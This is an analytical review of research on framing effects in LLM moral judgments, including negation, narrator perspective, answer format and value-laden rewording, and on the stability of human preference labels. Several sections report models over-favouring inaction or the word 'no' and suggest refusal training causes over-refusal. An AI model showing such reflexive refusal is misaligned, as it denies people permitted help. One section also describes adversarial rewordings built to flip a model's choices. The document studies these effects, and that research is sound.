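*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested how 16 models' answers to 14 moral dilemmas change when a proposal is reworded as a prohibition. The dilemmas come from fields such as medicine, business and war. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model is given either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and must answer "agree" or "disagree". Each model answered each version 30 times.

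Elkins and Chun compare the versions by converting every answer into a verdict on the act. Agreeing that he should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the versions minus the lowest.

Suppose a model answers each version ten times. It agrees with "should" three times, so its endorsement rate is 30%. It disagrees with "should not" six times, which gives an endorsement rate of 60%. The index is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. If the model had disagreed with "should not" three times, both rates would have been 30% and the index zero.

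| Models | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B, Phi-4-mini) | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models (versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1) | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-8B) | 37% | 21% |

The 77% is how often the small models answered "disagree" to "should not". They also answered "disagree" to "should" 76% of the time, so they usually rejected whatever they read rather than arguing for robbery and the other acts. Elkins and Chun attribute this to a failure to process the word "not", but a simple habit of disagreeing would produce the same numbers.

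Rejecting both statements isn't always a contradiction, because someone can reject a prohibition without endorsing the act. In another of the dilemmas, a weapons manufacturer offers a well-paid job to a poor parent with pacifist values. Someone who thinks the parent may take the job but doesn't have to can reject both "should" and "should not". But anyone who agrees that the parent should take the job has to reject the claim that the parent shouldn't.

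Two trained annotators read 198 of the answers, including the models' stated reasons, to determine what each answer meant. After settling their disagreements with the project lead, they found only one answer that treated the act as permissible but optional, so this defence rarely applies. The binary scoring counted 102 of the 198 answers as endorsements, but 39 of these (38%) did not endorse the act. Of those 39, 25 opposed it, and most of the rest were hedges or refusals. The annotators' sample deliberately included extra negated versions, where such errors are most common, so 38% is not the error rate for the whole study.

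The effect is much smaller when humans code the answers. Based on this coding, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34% of answers across all the models really supported the act under "should", compared with 26% under "should not". Under the negated versions, the rate of real support was about a third in every group of models, including the small ones. The remaining effect in the small models reflects incoherence more than a changed moral view. In 32% of their coded answers, the reasons contradicted the verdict, compared with 4.5% for the US commercial models. The answer form required the verdict before the reasons, which may have contributed to these contradictions.

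The annotators' work was also hard to automate. GPT-4o mini recognized clear support and clear opposition about as well as people did, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. A developer who relied on such a model to label answers would record uncertain answers and refusals as firm moral views.

The index for individual models ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small open models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. These scores use two further versions of each dilemma that change more than the polarity, so they measure sensitivity to several changes at once. One version is "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store." A model might reject this because it seems callous to tell a father not to save his child, but the rejection would still count as support for robbery.

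Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 on the index when it reasoned before answering and 0.47 when it didn't. That is a 57% reduction, but it comes from one pair of models, and the confidence intervals overlap. In a separate test on seven models, removing the randomness from sampling did not reduce the index, so chance alone doesn't explain why answers changed with framing.

### Who tells the story, and how the question is set

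The dilemmas discussed so far are artificial and very short. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B gave one of five verdicts on each post: the narrator is to blame, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed.

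Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits either turned the post into a third-person story about "the main person" or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. The researchers also ran the original posts through each model three times to measure how often its answers to the same text differed.

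| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Flip rate, surface edits | Flip rate, point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than the models' ordinary randomness. But the first column gives each model three chances to disagree with itself, while the flip rates compare one new answer with the most common of the three originals. If a model chooses between two verdicts on a case, a single new run on the same text would differ from the most common verdict only one third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. The fair comparison for the 7.5% is therefore roughly 3% to 5.5%, not 8.3%. Surface edits probably have a small effect of their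 own, most clearly in GPT-4.1.

The effect of point of view far exceeds the noise on either calculation, but its meaning is less certain. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and found that all preserved the core conflict. Even so, van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the narrator can alter how much agency, intention or social distance a reader infers, and these can matter morally. The first-person rewrite also replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" A person can be at fault for a mistake without having behaved like an asshole, so part of that rewrite's 21% flip rate may be a reasonable response to the new wording. The third-person rewrite had a flip rate of 27%.

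Verdicts changed most often when the original spread the blame or found nobody at fault, and least often when it blamed the other party. They also changed more often in cases where a model had given varied answers to the same text. Across all the rewrites, 58% of the changes affected whether the model blamed the narrator.

Rewrites that added a short remark meant to sway the model had a flip rate of 10.8%. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Self-justification also tended to backfire across the data set. These additions give the model some evidence about the narrator, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

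The format of the task also mattered. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured formats: verdict before explanation, explanation before verdict, and instructions placed in the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6% of the time. For unaltered posts, any two of the formats disagreed on 22% to 28% of verdicts.

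The researchers call format the largest source of instability, but the samples are not comparable. The 1,200 posts were split equally among four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full data set blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. Some of the extra disagreement therefore comes from the larger share of hard cases among the 1,200 posts.

Removing the structure had a much larger effect. When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, they tended to offer support and practical advice. Another model sorted these replies into the original categories, and 55% of the verdicts differed from those in the standard format. This sorting is imprecise, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample of replies, but they agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. The models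 put sole blame on the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9% when they could reply freely. A test that demands verdicts may be a poor guide to the moral advice that users receive.

Reasoning helped much less here than it did with Grok. Four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the 1,200 posts. One plausible explanation is that extra steps help a model avoid comprehension errors, such as missing the word "not", but can't settle a dispute in which the blame is unclear. Reasoning traces most often included a recheck of the conclusion in the cases where verdicts were least stable.

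The language of a question is also part of its framing. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. On dilemmas with human verdicts collected separately in each language, the models' agreement with those verdicts ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores don't measure how often a model's answer changes between languages, and weaker command of Hindi could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap means that a model's moral answers in English are a poor guide to its answers in other languages.

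### Descriptions that favour a value

Few of these tests frame an issue as advocates do, by choosing words that make one value prominent. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FRAGILE, to measure the effect of such wording and proposes a method, VALIGN, to reduce it. The benchmark contains 24,070 two-way choices about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles.

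Language models rewrote the choices in three ways. Value-laden versions reworded the scenario to emphasize a value such as security or independence. Temporal versions described one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones. Vivid versions described an option as an immediate, concrete action. Hwang and colleagues also produced ordinary paraphrases for comparison. Each cell below gives the flip rate for the framed version, followed by the rate for the paraphrase.

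| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Temporal | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vivid | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, but in their detailed results this is the figure for Llama 3.1 8B alone. The overall rates for Mistral and Qwen are 21.9% and 32.3%. Much of this flipping would happen with any rewording. Value-laden descriptions raised the flip rate 15 to 26 percentage points above the rate for paraphrases, and temporal ones raised it 7 to 18 points, while vivid descriptions didn't raise it.

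The frames were also adversarial. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option each model preferred, then wrote the framed version to favour the other. The flip rate is therefore a useful estimate of how often someone trying to manipulate the model would succeed, but a frame that a user chose without that aim would often reinforce the model's first choice and cause no flip.

A more serious concern is that the rewritten scenarios may change facts they are meant to keep fixed. On a 1-to-5 scale for preserving the facts, the value-laden versions averaged 4.4 from GPT-4.1 mini and 4.5 from human raters. But the pass mark was only 3, which allows one or two peripheral details to change, and the examples that Hwang and colleagues present as representative contain larger changes.

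One of these examples received the maximum score on every criterion. In the original, sacrificing a child "could prevent a future disaster that might extinguish human civilization". The rewritten version describes the disaster as "certain and absolute" and rules out alternatives by calling the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it". Someone who weighs lives by how likely they are to be lost has a good reason to answer the two versions differently.

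Other examples have the same problem. A value-laden rewrite changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits the claim that the post is harmful. A temporal rewrite, also with a perfect score, changes funding for a community's "immediate needs" to funding for its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different policy.

Temporal framing had its largest effects in medical triage, with flip rates of 79% for Llama, 56% for Mistral and 55% for Qwen. Urgency is often the main reason to treat one patient before another, so a model that gives priority to the patient whose need sounds more immediate may be using the information correctly. Vividness, which adds imagery without changing the probabilities or the timing, had no more effect than a paraphrase.

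FRAGILE provides good evidence that value-laden retellings can steer small models, but not that they do so when every relevant fact stays the same, because many of its pairs are probably not equivalent frames. For a benchmark of this size, people would need to check whether a careful reader could justify different answers to the two versions in each pair.

### The model's own earlier answer

In most of these tests, each question begins a new conversation. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model can see its previous answer. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026.

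The models allocated a medical resource between two patients by giving each a probability of receiving it. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 years of healthy life. In the main comparison, the chance of success was 85% for Person A and 82.5% for Person B, so A's expected benefit was 17 years and B's was 16.5. The models then made the same choice with one extra sentence about a social difference, for example that A was male and B was female. The instructions were to concentrate on clinical factors.

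In one condition, the extra sentence came in a second message in the same conversation, after the model's first answer. In the other, the model received everything in a new conversation. Gibson and colleagues compared the shifts for eight social attributes in each of the four models. The shift differed significantly between the conditions in 16 of these 32 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the model moved more probability towards Person B when it could see its earlier answer. DeepSeek mostly showed the opposite pattern.

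The added sentence is new information, so this is not a pure framing effect, but how much that information counts depends on how it is presented. When someone repeats a question with one new detail, the model may infer that the detail is supposed to matter. Framing studies that show a model both versions in a single conversation therefore have the same problem as studies that show both versions to the same person.

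## Do models inherit these effects from people or acquire them in training?

A language model whose answers shift with the wording of a question may have learned this from people, but training can also produce shifts that people don't show. The best evidence comes from giving people and models the same dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" regardless of what "no" meant, a bias that people didn't show.

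### The same dilemmas for people and models

In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to the same 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine as collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction over action when the outcomes do not justify it.

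Trolley cases are a poor test of omission bias because refusing to act also obeys the rule against killing. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes the remedy of including dilemmas where the moral rule requires action but weighing costs and benefits favors inaction. According to Dolan, the models in the first study preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule.

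Answering "no" often means doing nothing, so a model biased toward "no" can appear biased toward inaction. To tell the two biases apart, researchers have to vary the question and the situation separately. The first three rows below follow an illustration in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, and the fourth completes the pattern.

| Situation | Question | What "no" means |
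|---|---|---|
| You are in a meeting and your roommate needs help | Do you leave the meeting? | You don't act, and you don't help |
| You are in a meeting and your roommate needs help | Do you stay in the meeting? | You act, and you help |
| You are with your roommate before the meeting | Do you go to the meeting? | You don't act, and you help |
| You are with your roommate before the meeting | Do you stay with your roommate? | You act, and you don't help |

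The yes–no bias is the change in support for an act, such as leaving the meeting, when supporting it means answering "no" instead of "yes". It resembles the gap between "should" and "should not" in Elkins and Chun's test. Researchers measure omission bias by checking whether helping gets more support in the situation where it requires no action than in the one where it does. Averaging the two questions within each situation cancels out any leaning towards "no".

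Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in this spirit for a preregistered second study with 474 people. The models' omission bias appeared again, and so did the leaning towards "no". In a third study, also preregistered, 491 people and the models judged everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. The models showed both biases again, and Dolan reports that people showed neither. 404 Media gives these sizes:

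| Measure | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | About half | About half |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant not acting | About half | 99.25% |
| Average gap between "yes" and "no" versions | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

The models' answers in the first row resemble people's only because two tendencies of about equal strength, towards altruism and towards inaction, cancelled out. The tendencies opposed each other when the altruistic option required action, but when it required none, they combined and the models chose it almost unanimously.

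People disagree with one another, which keeps group averages away from the extremes, whereas a model may give nearly the same answer every time. The figure of 99.25% therefore doesn't measure how strongly a model favours an option. The human result is still hard to dismiss on these grounds, because when opinion is evenly split, even a weak general preference for inaction should move the average, and it hardly moved in the questions about helping.

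Some later tests don't separate the two biases. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, asked eight models about 218 pairs of scenarios. In one version of a typical pair, a friend will put down an injured deer only if told to, and in the other he will do so unless stopped. Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, because the deer suffers in one case and dies in the other. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and was lower for the larger model in each family. But a model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% even if it had no preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues also selected scenarios that divided a panel of simulated moral philosophers, and the average rate was about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

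In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Another was also fine-tuned, or trained further, as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the two biases.

Centaur's result suggests that neither fine-tuning in general nor training on people's recorded choices is enough to produce a leaning towards "no". The pretrained model's result is harder to interpret, because a model that handles questions poorly may answer almost at random and so seem unbiased. The comparison also covers only one model family, and turning a model into a chatbot combines several kinds of training. Cheung and colleagues conclude only that the biases "likely" come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

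### How a model could come to favour "no"

Models may learn some of their omission bias from pretraining text, which includes many discussions in which people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. Pretraining is a weaker explanation for why models favour "no" when people don't.

Raters are another possible source of the bias, even if their own answers to the dilemmas are consistent. Someone who would leave a meeting to help a roommate may still give a low rating to a chatbot that tells strangers to abandon their commitments. The bias would then come from raters' opinions about how a chatbot should behave. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training on "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". Cheung and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing raters' own answers to a set of dilemmas with their ratings of a chatbot's answers to the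 same dilemmas.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests could produce the bias even if the raters are consistent. Suppose the training data contain thousands of requests for help with something dangerous, and raters correctly prefer the refusal each time. No rater sees the same request in two wordings, so the labels contain no framing effect. The model may still learn to answer "no" whenever a question sounds morally risky, including when the question is whether to refrain.

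Finally, the bias may be an answering habit that has little to do with morality, such as favouring a particular word or the last option on a list. Such a habit could arise at any stage of training.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can strengthen human-like biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with versions tuned to follow instructions. One of their tests measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. In the first version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second, both chances are four times as high, so the $3,000 is certain. The bias score is the share of answers choosing the $3,000 in the second version minus the share in the first.

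The pretrained GPT-3 scored 0.00. A version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and a later version that also had RLHF scored 0.67. Mistral 7B rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning, and T5 from 0.09 to 0.17. The believability of a conclusion was also more likely to affect tuned models' judgments of whether an argument was valid. Results for a third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. These models are now old, and some of the increase may reflect a difference in scoring. The researchers read the tuned models' written answers, but for the pretrained models they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers.

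Two years later, three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), found in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that the pretrained model matters more than the instructions used to tune it. They started from two models that tuning had changed in different ways. OLMo's score for the certainty effect had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13, while T5's had risen. On valid arguments with believable conclusions, OLMo's score had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32, while T5's had risen from −0.03 to 0.50.

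The researchers then tuned each pretrained model separately on its own and the other model's instruction data, repeated each combination with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the instructions did not determine the biases. Most models also kept the original direction of their biases on the certainty effect and on valid arguments after the instruction data was swapped. The overall pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

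This evidence supports the claim that pretraining influences bias more than instruction data does better than it supports the claim that most bias comes from pretraining. The researchers used a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when models fall into tight, separate groups and is near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03, and random grouping 0.01. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so differences between them may not come from the pretraining text. The swapped data sets contained instructions with answers to imitate, not comparisons from raters, so the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF.

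The two findings are compatible. Tuning can bring out a bias that was barely detectable before, while the pretrained model influences which biases emerge and in which direction.

### Which stage of fine-tuning?

The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, released copies from successive stages of training, so researchers can test each copy to find out when a bias appears. After pretraining, the model learns to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the last stage, it earns rewards for answers that can be checked automatically.

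*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that every training stage added bias in the seven-billion-parameter (7B) version. The overall proportion of biased results roughly doubled to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the last stage. Much of the bias that the paper classifies as deep came from pretraining, while the later increases were mostly in bias it classifies as shallow.

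A preference for harmless options developed differently. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), this preference stayed flat in the 32B chat model through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then rose sharply with DPO. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 went through the same stages without acquiring it. The chat model's preference data ranked replies to users, while the reasoning model's ranked the quality of reasoning. Preference optimization therefore doesn't produce the bias by itself, and the content of the comparisons probably matters.

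Of these tests, this one is the closest to Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas, and it supports their suspicion about chatbot training. But a preference for harmless options differs from a preference for inaction or for the word "no". The test also can't show whether the cause is a general preference for cautious replies or a large number of justified refusals, because either would make harmless replies win more comparisons.

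Choices between gambles, which are closer to the disease problem, showed no such jump. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in OLMo 3's attitudes to risk from DPO or the last training stage. Its comparison begins after supervised fine-tuning, so these attitudes could come from that stage or from pretraining. A developer can't assume that all framing effects arise at the same stage of training.

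### A preference for a word

A model that answers "no" to an ordinary yes-or-no question is choosing a word, choosing a position on the page and rejecting the proposal, all at once. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three factors by testing ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. Huang asked the models both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, and put "yes" first in some versions and "no" first in others. Further versions replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B.

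Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest yes–no bias, at −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for −0.21. With neutral labels, Huang found no clear preference for rejecting the proposal. When the model reasoned first, its yes–no bias shrank by 0.70. The bias therefore looks much more like an answering habit than a cautious moral outlook.

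GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its yes–no bias was only −0.08 without reasoning, so it would pass a test that only reverses the question. But with neutral labels, it had a preference of 0.42 for whichever answer agreed with the question, the largest in the study. In the ordinary format, its other habits largely cancelled out this tendency to agree. Several of the newest models lean towards agreement, so a leaning towards "no" is not a fixed feature of chatbots.

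The wording of the answer options also affected older models' responses. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing neutral A/B options to "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* likewise found more negative judgments when models had to choose between two answers than when they used a continuous scale.

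Letting models answer in free text mostly avoids the problem. Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. The models committed to a course of action in about 97.5% of replies, and the two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time. The median correlation between these verdicts and the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas was 0.87.

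These results clarify what the yes–no bias consists of but not how a model acquires it. Refusal training could create a preference for the word "no" as easily as moral caution. Huang didn't test the models that Cheung and colleagues used, so word, position and verdict may have contributed to the bias in different proportions in those models.

### What cleaning the labels can't remove

A developer who finds a framing effect in a model might look for inconsistent raters. That will fail if the effect comes from pretraining, or if the model generalized from labels that were all reasonable. In the dangerous-requests example, a developer who audited the labels would find nothing wrong with any of them, and a model trained on the audited data would still say "no" too often. The developer would have to test the model with paired questions, ideally after each stage of training.

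For the same reason, a model's framing effect is not evidence that its raters share it. To find out whether they do, someone has to ask the raters the same questions, as Cheung and colleagues did with members of the public.

The case for letting a system inherit framing sensitivity depends on this comparison between models and people. If the aim is to be faithful to human judgment, developers should remove a bias towards "no" that people don't share. Omission bias is a harder case because people do show it in many settings, and whether it is an error is disputed. But even a developer who wanted to copy it would have to reduce it in models that favour inaction more than people do.

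Label cleaning becomes useful again when the labels come from a model. If a chatbot that tends to answer "no" rates the answers used to train its successor, this bias enters the preference data, and an audit with reversed questions could detect it.

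## How stable are the human judgments in preference data?

Developers usually ask a rater about each item only once, so they can't tell from the label whether the same person would answer differently tomorrow or if the item were worded differently. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing preference data for people who had scored similar items differently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to make the same decisions about kidney transplants over several days. Both groups found that people contradict themselves, and in the kidney study they did so fairly often on hard cases. The figures from preference data are less reliable, because many of the apparent contradictions were reasonable answers to different items.

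### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer and propose ways to tell them apart.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Researchers can test for non-attitudes by asking the same question again later, since someone without an opinion will often answer differently.

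A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on whatever the question draws attention to. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of the options until someone asks for one. Part of the evidence is that people may choose A over B but then rate B higher. One explanation, from the political scientist John Zaller, is that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the few that come to mind. The test is to reword the question without changing its content and see whether the answer changes.

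Measurement artifacts occur when the task is faulty, or when a rater misunderstands it or doesn't read the item. They show up as illogical scores on items whose quality is obvious. Raters may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each rater answers consistently. To detect it, researchers would have to interview the raters or check whether groups with similar views answer particular items differently.

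A genuine preference stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what they do.

In practice, the tests don't separate the four kinds cleanly. Someone who cares deeply about both sides of a dilemma and finds them almost equally strong may change their answer as often as someone with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside. The rewording test also works only with equivalent frames. If the new wording changes something relevant, a rater with a firm, genuine preference should change their answer and so fail the test.

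### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM is a data set of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They measured similarity by comparing the items' embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, and found 136 inconsistent pairs, or 19.9% of the similar pairs.

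Most of these 136 pairs don't show anyone changing their mind. In 70 of them, the prompt was identical but the replies differed, and a person may well like one reply more than another. Only 65 pairs had the same prompt and the same reply. In a further check on 43,933 pairs, the inconsistency rate was 55%, but that pool probably contains many more pairs of different replies, because PRISM participants saw up to four replies to their first message and two to each later one.

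Ghafouri and colleagues examined only the inconsistent scores, so neither percentage is the rate at which people give an identical reply a different score. Calculating that rate would also require counting the identical replies that received similar scores. They classified by hand the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
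|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A model repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model agrees that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

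The two scores given to identical replies differed by 35 points on average. But 18 of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar formulas, and only four involved ethical or political values. One likely reason is that models rarely produce the same text twice unless it is a short stock phrase.

Some of the repeat ratings may have been made on the same occasion. After the first turn, both replies a participant rated came from the same model. If both were the same greeting, a participant who thought the task required a choice might have moved the sliders apart.

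Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 formulaic cases as non-attitudes and three of the four value-laden cases as constructed preferences. They take this pattern as support for their categories. But they had classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, which largely guaranteed the pattern. PRISM shows that some raters give very different scores to the same text, but its four value-laden cases provide almost no evidence about moral judgments.

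### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Ratings of harm are closer to moral judgment. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Everyone rated every request, so researchers can compare one person's ratings of two similar requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Many of these differences were again sensible, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs contained one request that was worse than the other. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater had given the worse request the higher score.

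Similar requests may differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and kept at most two of them.

That leaves three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating, by version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
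| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 / 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 / 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 / 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum score to one reactor request and zero to the other.

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and all three decisions are open to dispute. The two Goldman Sachs requests are both harmless, but they are different questions because one is about senior executives in general and the other is about the chief executive. One of the security requests rules out exploiting the flaws, and by Ghafouri and colleagues' own criteria, a sign of protective intent makes a request less harmful. One reactor request is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. In the other,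 the goal is maximum power output, which sounds more like something a legitimate operator might want.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so we don't know how much two ratings of identical text would have differed. Some of the 16.7% must come from the difficulty of placing a judgment on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain the large gaps, because the data exclude people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters handled clear cases well. But an attentive person can still be very unsure how to score a technical request about boron levels in a reactor.

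Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between versions, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the pairs. They report that about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7 points. The sample is also too small to show how common the effect is.

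### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

A developer might respond to these findings by dropping the least consistent raters. To test the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person in PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within each theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from grouping the same person's ratings at random. A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates requests on the same theme similarly.

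This ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency, since requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones can get a higher ratio than someone who scores them all near 100.

The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, so filtering out inconsistent raters makes the collective verdict stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But in their detailed results, only 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half. Another 11 flipped when the panels came from the less consistent half, and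 the 18.6% seems to combine both. Removing a random half of the raters would also have flipped some borderline verdicts, so inconsistency doesn't explain all of the 11%.

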